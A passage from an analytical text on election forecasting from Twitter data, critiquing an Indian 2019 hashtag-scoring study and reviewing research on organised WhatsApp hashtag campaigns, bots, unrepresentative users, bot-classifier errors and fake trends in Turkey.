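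Knowing the result could also have influenced the hand labelling. One of the hashtags counted for Gandhi in Amethi was #rahulgandhiwayanad. Wayanad is a seat in the south of India where he also stood, and someone using that hashtag could be welcoming him there or accusing him of deserting Amethi. A labeller who had to choose one label for the whole hashtag, and who knew that he had lost Amethi, might reasonably lean towards the second reading. Labelling by people who did not know the results, or by several people working separately, would have reduced this risk, but the paper describes neither.

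The label also has to fit every post that uses the hashtag. One tweet that Gupta and colleagues reproduce calls Modi's remark about the late prime minister Rajiv Gandhi inappropriate, but includes #RajivGandhiChorHai ("Rajiv Gandhi is a thief") and the pro-Modi #NaMoAgain2019.

All three winners came from the BJP, so always choosing the BJP candidate would have matched the influence score exactly. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau, in *General Election*, lists 436 BJP candidates in 2019, of whom 303 won. The same rule would therefore have been right in 69 per cent of the seats the party contested. BJP candidates had an unusually well-organised following on Twitter, and the three contests cannot show whether the influence score identifies winners or BJP candidates. The team would have needed to include seats that the BJP lost to test this.

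Rahul Gandhi lost Amethi by about six points but won Wayanad with 65 per cent of the vote in the same election. Hashtags about a national politician come from all over the country, so a negative score based on them cannot explain both results.

Amethi is still the best evidence for the influence score. The BJP already held East Delhi and Bhopal, so predicting a repeat of the previous election would have called those two seats correctly. Amethi had elected Gandhi three times in a row, and the influence score put Irani ahead there. But it is a single seat, and the influence score got it right only after the team had seen the popularity score get it wrong.

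### The missing runner-up in East Delhi

The "vs" hashtags decided which candidates the study compared, and in East Delhi they left out the candidate who came second. Business Standard's *Gambhir wins East Delhi by 3,91,222 votes* (2019) gives the result:

| Candidate | Party | Vote share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gautam Gambhir | BJP | 55.35 |
| Arvinder Singh Lovely | Congress | 24.24 |
| Atishi Marlena | Aam Aadmi Party | 17.44 |

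Scroll.in's *BJP secures more than 50% votes in all seven seats in Delhi* (2019) also places Gambhir first, Lovely second and Marlena third. Twitter users had compared Gambhir, a former cricketer, with Marlena, but they left out Lovely, his closest competitor.

The omission did not change which candidate the method would have picked, since Gambhir beat both rivals easily. But the popularity score had little to do with votes. Gambhir and Marlena had nearly equal scores, or a volume share of about 50 to 50, yet Gambhir won 76 per cent of the votes cast for the two of them. Leaving out the Pirate Party had similarly made the German forecast of 2009 look accurate. In both cases, the choice of whom to count came before the counting, and nobody could check that choice from the forecast alone.

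The published chart also has a smaller flaw in its influence results. It gives the percentages of positive and negative uses for each candidate instead of the difference that the formula defines. The percentages still rank the candidates correctly in these three pairs, because each winner had more positive than negative uses and each loser had more negative than positive. They could give the wrong order if both candidates had more positive than negative uses. For example, a candidate with 1,000 uses, 90 per cent of them positive, has an influence score of 800, while one with 10,000 uses, 60 per cent of them positive, has a score of 2,000 despite the lower percentage.

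### Trends planned on WhatsApp

Indian journalists and activists had known for some time that political trends could be manufactured. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How People In India Are Manipulating Twitter Trends* found in 2017 that at least ten political hashtags had reached India's top ten in two months through organised campaigns, in which supporters received ready-made tweets to copy. Nearly two dozen other political hashtags trended in the same period, apparently without such help. One of the organised hashtags, #DemonetisationSuccess, stayed at number one for over ten hours, a day after India's central bank released figures suggesting that Modi's withdrawal of most banknotes had failed. Official BJP accounts and ministers then began using the hashtag.

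*Trend Alert* (Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of this manipulation. The team joined 664 public WhatsApp groups that supported the BJP or Modi, using profiles that identified them as researchers. They found 75 campaigns by searching for messages that named a Twitter hashtag and linked to a shared Google document. A typical message, headed "Trend Alert", gave the hashtag, the date and the starting time. The linked documents, which the organisers called tweet banks, held an average of 60 prepared tweets. The team collected 2.4 million tweets with the 75 hashtags and matched them against the prepared texts.

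Their most detailed example is #ModiMeinHaiDum, which means roughly that Modi is strong. Three weeks before voting began, an organiser asked the 250 members of one group to make it trend at 9 a.m. on 19 March and linked to 100 prepared tweets. The campaign then went as follows:

| Time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 7:47 a.m. | A user whose profile mentions the BJP's social media team posts the first tweet on the list |
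| About 8:50 a.m. | Posting takes off, ten minutes early |
| 9:05 a.m. | 68 users have posted almost 500 prepared tweets |
| 9:30 a.m. | The hashtag has 4,800 tweets and is trending across India |
| 5 p.m. | It leaves the trending list after about eight hours |
| End of the day | It has 46,000 tweets, and 416 users have posted from the list |

The other campaigns were similar in size. On average, 141 people copied tweets from the list, and the hashtag ended with 42,400 tweets. Most campaigns began to trend after about 5,000 tweets in half an hour. A few hundred volunteers could raise a count by tens of thousands because the total also included retweets and tweets from users who joined the conversation once it was under way.

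Jakesch and colleagues report that 69 of the 75 hashtags trended across India. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same campaigns, reports 62, perhaps because it counts only hashtags that trended nationally on the day of the campaign. By either count, more than 80 per cent trended. Trending itself brought in a modest number of extra tweets. News outlets picked up 32 of the 75 campaigns.

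WhatsApp shows little about a group's administrators beyond a phone number, so the organisers were hard to identify. Two findings suggest the BJP was involved. For 42 of the 75 campaigns, supporters could also post the prepared tweets through the volunteer section of Modi's official app. Of the 50 people who joined more than ten campaigns, 16 described themselves as members of the BJP's social media team, six were prominent BJP politicians, and 18 more mentioned a link with the party or with an allied Hindu nationalist organisation.

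The researchers also estimated how many campaigns they had missed. Once retweets were removed, all 75 campaign hashtags had more than 20 per cent repeated tweets, while almost none of the hashtags for India's 50 largest cities, such as #mumbai, did. They then examined every hashtag with at least 500 tweets that five or more known participants had used. Of these, 1,131 passed the 20 per cent mark and 624 passed a stricter mark of 35 per cent. The estimates cover several years, including state elections in 2017, but the number of campaigns peaked in February, March and April 2019. City names are an easy comparison because people seldom repeat a slogan when they tag a city. A popular party slogan might contain more repetition without any organiser, so the stricter figure is safer.

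### Bots for and against Modi

Volunteers were only one source of artificial volume. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch*, a report by a research group that investigates online manipulation, examined two hashtags from 9 and 10 February 2019, when Modi visited the southern state of Tamil Nadu. Accounts that welcomed him used #TNwelcomesModi, and opponents used #GoBackModi. DFRLab looked at nearly 50,000 tweets from the time each hashtag was taking off:

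| | #TNwelcomesModi | #GoBackModi |
|---|---|---|
| Total mentions over two days | 777,000 | 447,000 |
| Tweets examined | 49,727 | 49,538 |
| Accounts that posted them | 891 | 7,394 |
| Share from the 50 busiest accounts (%) | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Share that were retweets (%) | 69.7 | 73.9 |
| Manipulation score | 124 | 47 |

The busiest account in favour of Modi posted the hashtag once every 15 seconds or so for more than seven hours. The busiest account against him managed one post every 5.3 seconds for more than three hours. The manipulation score, which researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute first published, combines three features of the traffic:

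$$\text{score} = \frac{R}{10} + F + U$$

Here $R$ is the percentage of the traffic that was retweets, $F$ is the percentage that came from the 50 busiest accounts, and $U$ is the average number of tweets per account. Three mostly organic topics that DFRLab had examined earlier all scored below 12, and three that bots and organised users had inflated scored above 30. The score adds percentages to an average, so it is meaningful only for ranking hashtags against one another. It can also vary with the number of tweets examined, so the group kept the two samples almost the same size.

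A forecaster who used these two hashtags to measure opinion would have found 63 per cent of the volume under the welcoming hashtag, in a state where the BJP had historically been weak. The number of users points the other way, as the #GoBackModi sample had about eight times as many. That comparison is rough, because the first sample covers almost eight hours and the second just over three. The bots may have changed few minds, since most had few followers, but they could still raise the tweet count.

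### How a manufactured trend enters the scores

Gupta and colleagues used Twitter's trending lists to choose which hashtags to collect. The organisers of the 75 campaigns were trying to get their hashtags onto those lists, and in most cases they succeeded. Their activity peaked during the months of collection. The researchers could therefore have selected a hashtag that volunteers had pushed onto the list at 9:30 that morning and treated it as a sign of what voters were discussing. They report no check for coordinated posting.

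Dropping retweets, one of their data-cleaning steps, would have removed around 70 per cent of the bot-driven tweets for #TNwelcomesModi. It would have done much less against a tweet bank, because volunteers post the prepared texts as new tweets.

The two papers do not show how many manufactured hashtags entered the scores. #amethiwithsmritidi, which counted for Irani, has the same form as #MizoramWithModi, one of the WhatsApp campaigns, but ordinary supporters also write slogans like that.

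A made-up contest shows how much one campaign could matter. Candidate A is famous and disliked, and candidate B is less well known but better liked:

| | Favourable uses | Unfavourable uses | Popularity score | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | −20,000 |
| B | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

A leads on popularity and B on influence, much as Gandhi and Irani did. A's supporters then run one campaign the size of #ModiMeinHaiDum, adding 46,000 favourable uses. This raises A's popularity score to 106,000 and influence score to 26,000, putting A ahead on both measures although no voter has changed sides. Any campaign of more than 40,000 favourable uses would have done the same.

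Campaigns can also attack. Several of the WhatsApp messages targeted the opposition, including one for #RaFailGandhi, a pun on Gandhi's name and a disputed purchase of Rafale fighter jets. Suppose that A's side puts the 46,000 posts into a hostile hashtag about B instead:

| | Favourable uses | Unfavourable uses | Popularity score | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | −20,000 |
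| B | 30,000 | 56,000 | 86,000 | −26,000 |

The attack makes B the more "popular" candidate, but it also gives A the lead in influence, even though A has gained no friendly posts. Subtracting hostile posts, which was meant to correct the popularity score, thus gives organisers a second way to change the result.

The 46,000 tweets for #ModiMeinHaiDum probably included many retweets, which Gupta and colleagues would have removed. If half were retweets, it would take two campaigns of that size to have the effect in the example, and the BJP's supporters ran hundreds of campaigns.

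Such campaigns were a small part of the conversation across the whole election. Even if Jakesch and colleagues retrieved only half of the tweets for their 75 hashtags, the low end of their estimate, the total would be about 1 per cent of the 396 million conversations that Twitter reported, too few to change an overall count much. But the scores for a single contest use at most ten hashtags per candidate, so one campaign's hashtag could outweigh all the others.

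### Manipulation or participation

Most of the volunteers in the WhatsApp groups were neither bots nor paid workers. Jakesch and colleagues found no evidence of payment, and most participants joined only one or two campaigns, whereas paid workers or bots would have joined more. There is little reason to doubt that the volunteers supported Modi. Parties have long given supporters slogans, placards and leaflets to display, and people don't expect the supporters to have written them. Leaving ethics aside, an advertising executive whom BuzzFeed News interviewed about the 2017 campaigns called the practice "marketing 101".

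The case for calling these organised hashtag campaigns manipulation is that other users couldn't see the organising. Someone who finds a hashtag on the trending list can't tell that an organiser chose it, set the hour and wrote the text, whereas a crowd at a rally is visibly a party crowd. Some of the organisers also tried to hide the common source. One message told supporters, "Please don't just copy paste the sample tweets, please alter it a bit." They would have had little reason to ask for this if they only wanted to help people express themselves.

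Twitter's rules banned coordinating with others, or paying them, to amplify something artificially, but allowed people to coordinate to express support for a cause. In 2020 Twitter suspended accounts belonging to workers whom Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign had hired to post its messages, and said it would act against anyone who behaved in substantially the same way. It also shut down an app through which an American conservative group distributed prepared tweets. By August 2020 Jakesch and colleagues had seen no significant action against the Indian volunteers. Unlike Bloomberg's workers, the volunteers were unpaid, but the American app is a closer parallel, which makes the difference in treatment harder to explain.

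The researchers also found messages and lists of tweets similar to the BJP's in Congress party WhatsApp groups, but they did not measure how many campaigns Congress ran.

#ModiMeinHaiDum was a clear case of coordinated amplification. Whether it was also dishonest depends on how much weight one gives to sincere support and how much to a hidden organiser. A reasonable test is whether the campaign would have worked equally well if every tweet had carried the words "posted at the request of the BJP". A rally would pass that test. A trend that depends on looking spontaneous would not.

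The answer matters less to a forecaster than it might seem, because bots and volunteers both inflate a party's count. In the equation given earlier, bots add fake posts, $f_i$, while volunteers raise the number of posts per supporter, $r_i$. Removing every fake account would eliminate $f_i$ but leave $r_i$ inflated.

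## Who posts about politics and what their posts express

Even without fake accounts or organised campaigns, post counts could differ greatly from the vote. A platform's users differ from the electorate, the users who post about politics differ from other users, and many political posts do not express support for anyone.

### Users and voters

The best figures for Britain come from the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey of voters. Two of its researchers, Jon Mellon and Chris Prosser, compared people who used Twitter with people who did not. Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible* reports the votes of each group:

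| Vote | Twitter users (%) | Everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General election, 2015 | Labour 37, Conservative 31 | Labour 31, Conservative 38 |
| EU referendum, 2016 | Remain 68, Leave 32 | Remain 46, Leave 54 |
| General election, 2017 | Labour 54, Conservative 27 | Labour 39, Conservative 45 |

Facebook users leaned the same way but less strongly: 54 per cent backed Remain in 2016, and Labour led by 46 to 36 in 2017. Mellon and Prosser found that the demographics of Twitter users, especially their age, explained the gap in 2015, and Prosser found the same in the 2017 data. Young people had swung towards Labour, and Twitter had many young users. Weighting a sample of users by age and other traits should therefore remove most of the bias.

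Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) found that adult Twitter users in the United States were younger than the general public and more likely to be Democrats. Later that year, Pew estimated that 22 per cent of American adults used Twitter.

Some researchers link accounts to official records instead of relying on surveys, in which people report their own habits. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) matched names and locations from a large sample of tweets to a commercial file of registered voters. Keeping only one-to-one matches left nearly one million accounts. This panel still had a higher share of men than Pew's 2021 survey of Twitter users. It also left out anyone who tweeted under a false name, and frequent posters were more likely to be included because the study found accounts through tweets.

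All the user surveys described here date from before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and the mix of users may have changed since.

### The few who write most of the posts

Phillips and colleagues repeat the finding that 3.9 per cent of users wrote 44.3 per cent of the political tweets in the 2009 German data. The original paper by Tumasjan and colleagues says only that 4 per cent of users wrote more than 40 per cent of the messages. The exact figures come from adding the last two rows of its table, which is easier to read in the Tumasjan and colleagues paper of 2011:

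| Tweets per user | Users | Share of users (%) | Tweets | Share of tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,064 | 50.3 | 7,064 | 10.2 |
| 2 to 5 | 4,625 | 32.9 | 13,353 | 19.3 |
| 6 to 20 | 1,820 | 12.9 | 18,191 | 26.2 |
| 21 to 79 | 463 | 3.3 | 15,990 | 23.1 |
| 80 or more | 84 | 0.6 | 14,710 | 21.2 |

Half the users tweeted once in 38 days, while the 84 busiest averaged 175 tweets each. These counts cover 69,318 tweets, about two-thirds of those the team collected. These are probably the tweets that named a party rather than a politician.

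Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information remains when some people count more than others. If user $j$ wrote $w_j$ tweets, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The group averages in the table imply that the tweets of 14,056 people had, at best, the random error of a poll of about 1,430 people. The true figure is lower because users within each group also differ. A poll of 1,430 is large enough to be acceptable, so concentration alone does not ruin a forecast. The larger risk is that the busiest people favour one side.

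Individual accounts in the German data were partisan. Tumasjan and colleagues found 57 accounts with "CDU" in their names and 82 with "SPD". The CDU accounts named their own party in 83.9 per cent of their messages, and the SPD accounts named theirs in 81.9 per cent. The team suggested that the large number of participants had kept heavy users from skewing the totals. Alternatively, the established parties' enthusiasts may have roughly offset one another, which would explain why adding the Pirates, whose supporters posted far more than others, ruined the forecast.

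Posting in the United States is just as concentrated. In 2019 Pew found that the most active 10 per cent of adult users wrote 80 per cent of all tweets by American adults. It then studied a random sample of adults with public accounts and found that only 39 per cent tweeted about national politics between June 2018 and June 2019. Courthouse News reported that 6 per cent of users wrote 73 per cent of the tweets on the subject. Since 22 per cent of adults used Twitter, that 6 per cent made up at most about 1.3 per cent of American adults.

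Pew Research Center set a low threshold for the 6 per cent it called "prolific political tweeters". It included anyone who posted at least ten tweets in the year if at least a quarter of them mentioned national politics, so three political tweets could be enough.

Sampling tweets instead of accounts can further increase the weight of busy users. A user picked at random from the German table has a 3.9 per cent chance of being in the top two groups, while a user found by picking a random tweet has a 44.3 per cent chance. In *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020), over 65 per cent of the accounts found by sampling tweets had posted more than a hundred political tweets, compared with 12 per cent or less in the other groups, including one sampled by account.

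### Why reweighting helps only in part

Pollsters correct unrepresentative samples by weighting. If young people make up 40 per cent of a sample but 20 per cent of the electorate, each young respondent gets a weight of one half. Forecasters can do the same with Twitter users if they know or can guess users' age, sex and region. This works when the people in each group who post vote like the rest of that group.

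Pew's prolific political tweeters were unusually active in politics. In the previous year, 57 per cent had contacted an elected official, 38 per cent had given money to a campaign and 34 per cent had attended a political rally or event. In *Political discussions on Twitter during elections*, Barberá and Rivero studied 12,000 Spanish users during the 2011 general election and 50,000 American users during the 2012 presidential election, all of whom had tweeted about a leading candidate. The users divided almost evenly between left and right, but those furthest from the centre posted most. American conservatives also tended to post more than liberals. The full paper, *Understanding the political representativeness of Twitter users* (2014), drew on nearly 70 million tweets and found that people who wrote about politics tended to be male and to live in cities.

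A hypothetical election shows the limit of weighting. It has 10,000 voters under 50 and 10,000 aged 50 or over. Party A wins 60 per cent of the younger group and 40 per cent of the older one, which gives it half the vote. In each group, supporters of A and of its rival, B, are equally likely to use the platform, but 20 per cent of A's supporters on the platform post about the election, compared with 10 per cent of B's.

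| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Platform users | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| A's supporters who post | 480 | 80 |
| B's supporters who post | 160 | 60 |
| A's share of those who post (%) | 75.0 | 57.1 |

Of the 780 people who post, 560 (71.8 per cent) support A. A forecaster who knows everyone's age and correctly gives the two age groups equal weight estimates A's support at 66.1 per cent, which is still 16 points too high. Counting each person once would not reduce the error, because the example already does so.

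The remaining error comes from the difference in posting rates. If a party has a share $v$ of a group and its supporters are $k$ times as likely to post as its opponents, its share of those who post is

$$\frac{kv}{kv + 1 - v}$$

With $k = 2$, a true share of 60 per cent appears as 75 per cent. Census tables don't list $k$, so to estimate it a forecaster would have to ask people who don't post how they plan to vote, which means running a poll.

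Weighting also requires information that Twitter does not collect. Barberá and Rivero compare studying the platform to walking into a noisy bar and hearing voices while knowing little about the speakers. Jungherr and colleagues accept that researchers can use advanced methods to draw valid conclusions from skewed samples, but only if they know who is in the sample and the relationship between sample and population is reasonably stable. They argue that Twitter meets neither condition.

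For *Politics on Twitter*, Pew Research Center collected 959,254 tweets that 942 adults had posted between May 2020 and May 2021, and classed a third as political. According to Hedgeye's *NewsWire* (2022), an investment firm's newsletter, people aged 50 or over wrote 78 per cent of these political tweets, and women wrote 70 per cent. Older people therefore wrote most of the political tweets, although Twitter's users were younger than the public. Barberá and Rivero had found that mostly men wrote about politics in 2011 and 2012. Both findings may be right, because Barberá and Rivero counted people and Pew counted tweets, but a forecaster who applied weights from one to the other would make the error worse. Because a small share of users write most political tweets, a few dozen people could also have produced much of Pew's breakdown.

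Posts on social media can favour one side even when the people who use it for politics lean towards the other. In May 2019, before Britain's elections to the European Parliament, McKay and Beatson (2019) found in *People who use social media for politics skew Labour and Remain* that people who used social media for politics leaned towards Remain. Yet Twitter users shared more content from the Brexit Party than from all the Remain parties combined. The Brexit Party came first with about 31 per cent of the vote, but the pro-Remain parties together won about 40 per cent. Quartz's *UK election result shows Twitter doesn't speak for most voters* describes how hashtags such as #KickBorisOut and #VoteTheToriesOut filled Twitter on the day of Britain's general election that December, which the Conservatives won with a majority.

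### Support or attention

Even a researcher who knew who wrote every post might not know what the number of posts measures. Social scientists test whether a measure agrees with established measures of the same thing, and whether it agrees better with measures of something else. Jungherr and colleagues argue that forecasters had tried only the first test and had never asked whether tweets track attention to parties instead of support for them.

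They examined the German federal election of 22 September 2013. From 6.7 million messages with political keywords, they kept the 1.39 million posted from 1 July to election day by people who used Twitter in German. They counted mentions of eight parties, the six in parliament plus the Pirates and the new, eurosceptic AfD (Alternative for Germany). They also measured approval in three ways: by labelling 6,479 tweets by hand, by running an automated classifier, and by counting the hashtags German users add to mark approval or disapproval, such as #cdu+ and #cdu-.

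| Predictor of the 2013 vote | MAE (points) |
|---|---|
| Opinion polls | 1.07 |
| 2009 result repeated (without the AfD, founded later) | 3.58 |
| Share of keyword mentions | 7.36 |
| Share of hashtag mentions | 9.68 |
| Share of positive tweets, labelled by hand | 13.08 |
| Share of positive tweets, labelled by software | 14.79 |
| Share of positive hashtags | 16.77 |

Measures of approval did worse than plain counts because the people who openly praise a party on Twitter are an even narrower group. The AfD and the Pirates together received 78 per cent of the positive hashtags but 6.9 per cent of the vote. Counting users instead of tweets gave errors of around 20 points, mainly because many users named several parties, so the shares added up to far more than 100 per cent.

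The AfD's hashtags show that total counts are a poor measure of opinion. Users posted almost equal numbers of positive and negative hashtags about the party (24,845 and 24,929), but 1,010 people wrote the positive ones and 2,803 wrote the negative ones. Counting only mentions would have made the party look very popular.

A scandal raises the number of posts as readily as enthusiasm does, because people post when something happens. A contented supporter has no new reason to post from one day to the next, while a gaffe or a defeat gives supporters, opponents and journalists something to post about on the same day. In the equation for a party's count, $p_i$, $r_i$ and $h_i$ all rise while the vote share, $v_i$, stays the same or falls.

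The Liberals (FDP) are the clearest case of a party that drew many tweets but few votes. Tweets about them jumped on 15 September 2013, when they failed to enter Bavaria's state parliament, and stayed high in the last week before the federal election as people speculated that they would lose their federal seats too. On the party's busiest day, users posted 10,323 tweets with its hashtags, compared with 319 on a median day. It received at most 109 positive hashtags in a day, and at most 632 negative ones. The FDP had 13.2 per cent of hashtag mentions over the whole period but won 4.8 per cent of the vote, about a third of its 2009 share, and dropped out of the federal parliament.

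Mentions of the two largest parties peaked on 1 September, the day of the televised debate between their leaders. Shares of mentions also varied far more than opinion normally does. The variance of the Pirates' daily hashtag share was about a hundred times that of their poll rating. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that mentions reflect the attention of politically vocal Twitter users. They inferred this from the dates of the peaks and did not compare the counts with a separate daily measure of attention, so the evidence that mentions do not reflect support is stronger than the evidence that they reflect attention.

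### Whether trends survive the bias

A biased sample can still show trends in public opinion if the bias stays constant. Pack argues in *Political views of Twitter users do not match the wider population* that trends on Twitter may still match those in the wider population, but British figures suggest that Twitter's bias changes. Between 2015 and 2017, Labour's lead among Twitter users grew by 21 points, while the gap between the parties among everyone else closed by one point.

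Jungherr and colleagues tested the idea by fitting a straight line to each party's poll ratings and another to its share of hashtag mentions. Multiplying the daily slopes by the 83 days from 1 July to 22 September gives these changes:

| Party | Change in polls (points) | Change in hashtag share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | −1.3 | −5.1 |
| SPD | +1.1 | −1.7 |
| Die Linke | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Grüne | −4.5 | +2.7 |
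| FDP | +0.6 | +7.7 |
| AfD | +1.6 | +10.9 |
| Piraten | 0.0 | −12.0 |

Hashtag shares moved in the same direction as the polls for four of the seven parties, but the trend for those four was between two and thirteen times too large. Daily correlations between hashtag shares and polls ranged from −0.29 to 0.32. The campaign was uneventful and the polls barely moved, so even a good measure would have had little change to detect, and Jungherr and colleagues warn against generalising from one election. The Greens were the exception, falling more than four points in the polls while their hashtag share rose. Users posted 5,076 negative hashtags about the party and 688 positive ones, so criticism may have driven much of the increase.

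Research elsewhere is mixed, as Phillips and colleagues show. O'Connor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the sentiment of tweets about Barack Obama and his approval ratings. Marchetti-Bowick and Chambers found a correlation of only 0.22 when they applied the same method to slightly different dates, but they raised it to 0.64 with better software. O'Connor's team also used tweets to predict the next month's index of American consumer confidence, with a correlation of 0.78. Previous values of the index predicted it slightly better, at 0.80, and combining them with the tweets raised the correlation to 0.81.

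The strongest result in favour of trends comes from Portugal. Saleiro and colleagues estimated the popularity of five politicians from 2011 to 2014 with an average error of 0.63 points, smaller than the error from repeating the last published poll. They fitted their model to poll results, so the tweets helped update polls but could not replace them.

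## Bots and manufactured trends

Some of the busiest accounts in a political debate belong to devoted supporters, and others are automated. Forecasters need a reliable way to tell them apart so they can remove the bots and come closer to counting people, and investigators need one to find evidence of manipulation.

### How many bots take part

Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, made an early, much-cited estimate of bot activity in the election discussion on Twitter. They collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October 2016, using 23 hashtags and keywords about the race. They estimated that about 400,000 of the accounts (15 per cent) were bots, and that these wrote 3.8 million of the tweets (19 per cent).

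Twitter limited data requests, so the researchers could test only the 50,000 most active accounts, which had written 12.6 million of the tweets. Their software classed 7,183 of these accounts as bots. Those accounts wrote 2.3 million tweets, or 11 per cent of the collection. The rest of the estimate assumes that bots were equally common among the untested accounts, which is doubtful. The tested accounts had posted about 250 tweets each on average, and the others about three. The software treats constant posting as one sign of a bot, so bots were probably less common among the untested accounts.

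People produced most of the sudden jumps in these data, and bots made up a smaller share of the peaks than of everyday traffic. In a quiet week, accounts classed as human posted 5,000 to 10,000 tweets an hour and those classed as bots posted 1,000 to 2,000. After the televised debates, the human rate reached 60,000 to 80,000 an hour, while the bot rate peaked at about 10,000. Bessi and Ferrara attribute the difference to bots posting their message whatever happens, whereas people respond to events.

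*What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) compared bots and humans using about 5 billion tweets from 200 million users. The tweets, from 2018 to 2021, concerned seven events, including elections in Asia, Canada and the United States, the coronavirus pandemic and two superhero films. A program called BotHunter classed about 20 per cent of users as bots on average, but 43 per cent in the 2020 US election. It also classed about 20 per cent as bots in other data from 2023 to 2025.

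The accounts classed as bots used more hashtags, posted more often and retweeted more, while humans wrote more replies and quote posts. Bots therefore count for more in any score that adds up hashtag uses, such as the popularity score in the Indian study.

Ng and Carley suggest that analysts should treat a bot share well above 20 per cent as a possible sign of manipulation. This only works if the bot-detection program makes about the same mistakes in every debate. But partisans who retweet all day during an election behave rather like bots, so the jump to 43 per cent could come from more automation, more enthusiasm or both.

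### How bot classifiers work and where they fail

A bot classifier learns from accounts already labelled as bots or humans. Its developers calculate features of each account, such as its age, its number of followers, the time between its posts and the share of posts that are retweets. A learning algorithm then finds the combinations of features that best separate the two groups. The classifier gives each new account a score, usually from 0 (probably human) to 1 (probably a bot), and researchers count every account above a chosen threshold as a bot. Botometer, the best-known classifier, examines more than a thousand features. Bessi and Ferrara used it under its earlier name, BotOrNot, with a threshold of 0.5, and later studies have used 0.43 and 0.76.

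A classifier also learns any errors in its training labels. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) reports that TwiBot-22, a set of one million Twitter users, was labelled by combining eight hand-made labels with the output of seven existing classifiers. A program trained on this set partly learns to repeat the older classifiers' judgements.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer mostly on accounts that nobody could mistake: members of the US Congress and the German parliament on one side, and accounts openly described as bots on the other. They added a set that Botometer's makers had labelled themselves. They scored 4,134 accounts in all, once a day for three months in 2019. Because most Twitter users are human, they then resampled the accounts so that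 15 per cent were bots, and applied the strict threshold of 0.76. For 100,000 accounts, 15,000 of them bots, their percentages give approximately these results:

| | All accounts tested | German politicians and bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Humans flagged | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Precision (%) | 59 | 24 |
| Bots missed (%) | 80 | 90 |

Humans ran 41 per cent of the flagged accounts in the whole set and 76 per cent of those in the German set. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom Botometer had scored above the threshold and found automation in one account, where the politician's Facebook posts were also sent to Twitter automatically. Most of the others had hardly tweeted during the period.

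Errors of this size can make a bot count almost useless as an estimate. Let $\pi$ be the true share of bots, $s$ the share of bots that the program flags, and $f$ its false-positive rate. The share of all accounts that it flags is

$$q = \pi s + (1 - \pi) f$$

In the German set, the program flags 10 per cent of bots ($s$) and about 5.6 per cent of human accounts ($f$). It would therefore flag 6.3 per cent of all accounts if 15 per cent were bots, and 5.6 per cent if none were. A researcher who found 6 per cent of accounts flagged would have learned very little about how many bots there were.

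The scores also change over time. Over the three months, 27.2 per cent of the openly declared bots scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others. Boichak, Hemsley and colleagues (2021), in *Not the Bots You Are Looking For*, used Botometer to score 15,352 accounts that had retweeted German politicians in the 2017 election. It classed 12 per cent of them as bots, and 17 per cent of the same accounts eleven months later. They suggest that many users had gone quiet after the election, which made them look more like bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's inactive politicians fit this explanation.

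Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test of Botometer included politicians, who are not typical users, and a later version of the tool performed better. Botometer does pick up real differences. Given a random US politician and a random bot from the test, it gave the bot the higher score 93 per cent of the time. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) therefore go too far when they conclude, in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, that studies based on the tool have investigated only false positives and artefacts. Their criticism is fairer when applied to estimates of how many bots there are, because even a low false-positive rate produces many errors when most accounts are human.

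Counting accounts instead of retweets is an easy way to remove some inflation without deciding who is a bot. Boichak and colleagues found that one tweet by Alice Weidel, a leader of the AfD, had 1,212 retweets from only 266 accounts, so counting accounts cuts its total by more than three-quarters.

### Fake trends in Turkey and on the worldwide list

In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021) looked for a pattern that genuine users almost never produce, rather than scoring accounts one by one. In the campaigns they studied, many accounts posted a chosen keyword among random Turkish words at about the same time, and the operators soon deleted the posts. Twitter's trending algorithm did not account for deletions, so the keyword appeared on the trending list even though the posts were gone.

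The team found these campaigns in an archive of 1 per cent of all tweets that also recorded deletions. They hand-labelled 4,255 Turkish trends, 838 of which were fake, and used them to build a simple rule based on the number of deleted nonsense tweets. On trends set aside for testing, the rule caught 98.9 per cent of the fakes with no false alarms. Applied to June 2015 to September 2019, it found 19,485 keywords that became fake trends and 108,682 accounts that helped promote them. The rule works because the posts made no sense, so it would miss a campaign with sensible posts, such as one that used a language model to write them.

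Between 18 June and 1 September 2019, a period that included the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election, the team also recorded the top 50 trends in Turkey and worldwide every five minutes. On an average day, fake trends made up 47.5 per cent of the top five in Turkey and 19.7 per cent of the top ten worldwide. All the fake trends they identified were Turkish, and they found no clear case when they searched other countries' trends. The worldwide figure therefore reflects Turkish campaigns large enough to reach the global top ten, not fake trends from other countries.

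Most of the fake trends had nothing to do with elections. Of the 6,566 keywords from 2019, 2,131 advertised betting sites and other illicit services, 1,219 were appeals to the government for things such as jobs, and 802 were political. The operators seem to have sold their services to anyone. One group of accounts promoted 80 trends for the governing party, the AKP, and 80 for its main rival, the CHP. A fake trend that favours a party therefore does not show that the party ordered it.

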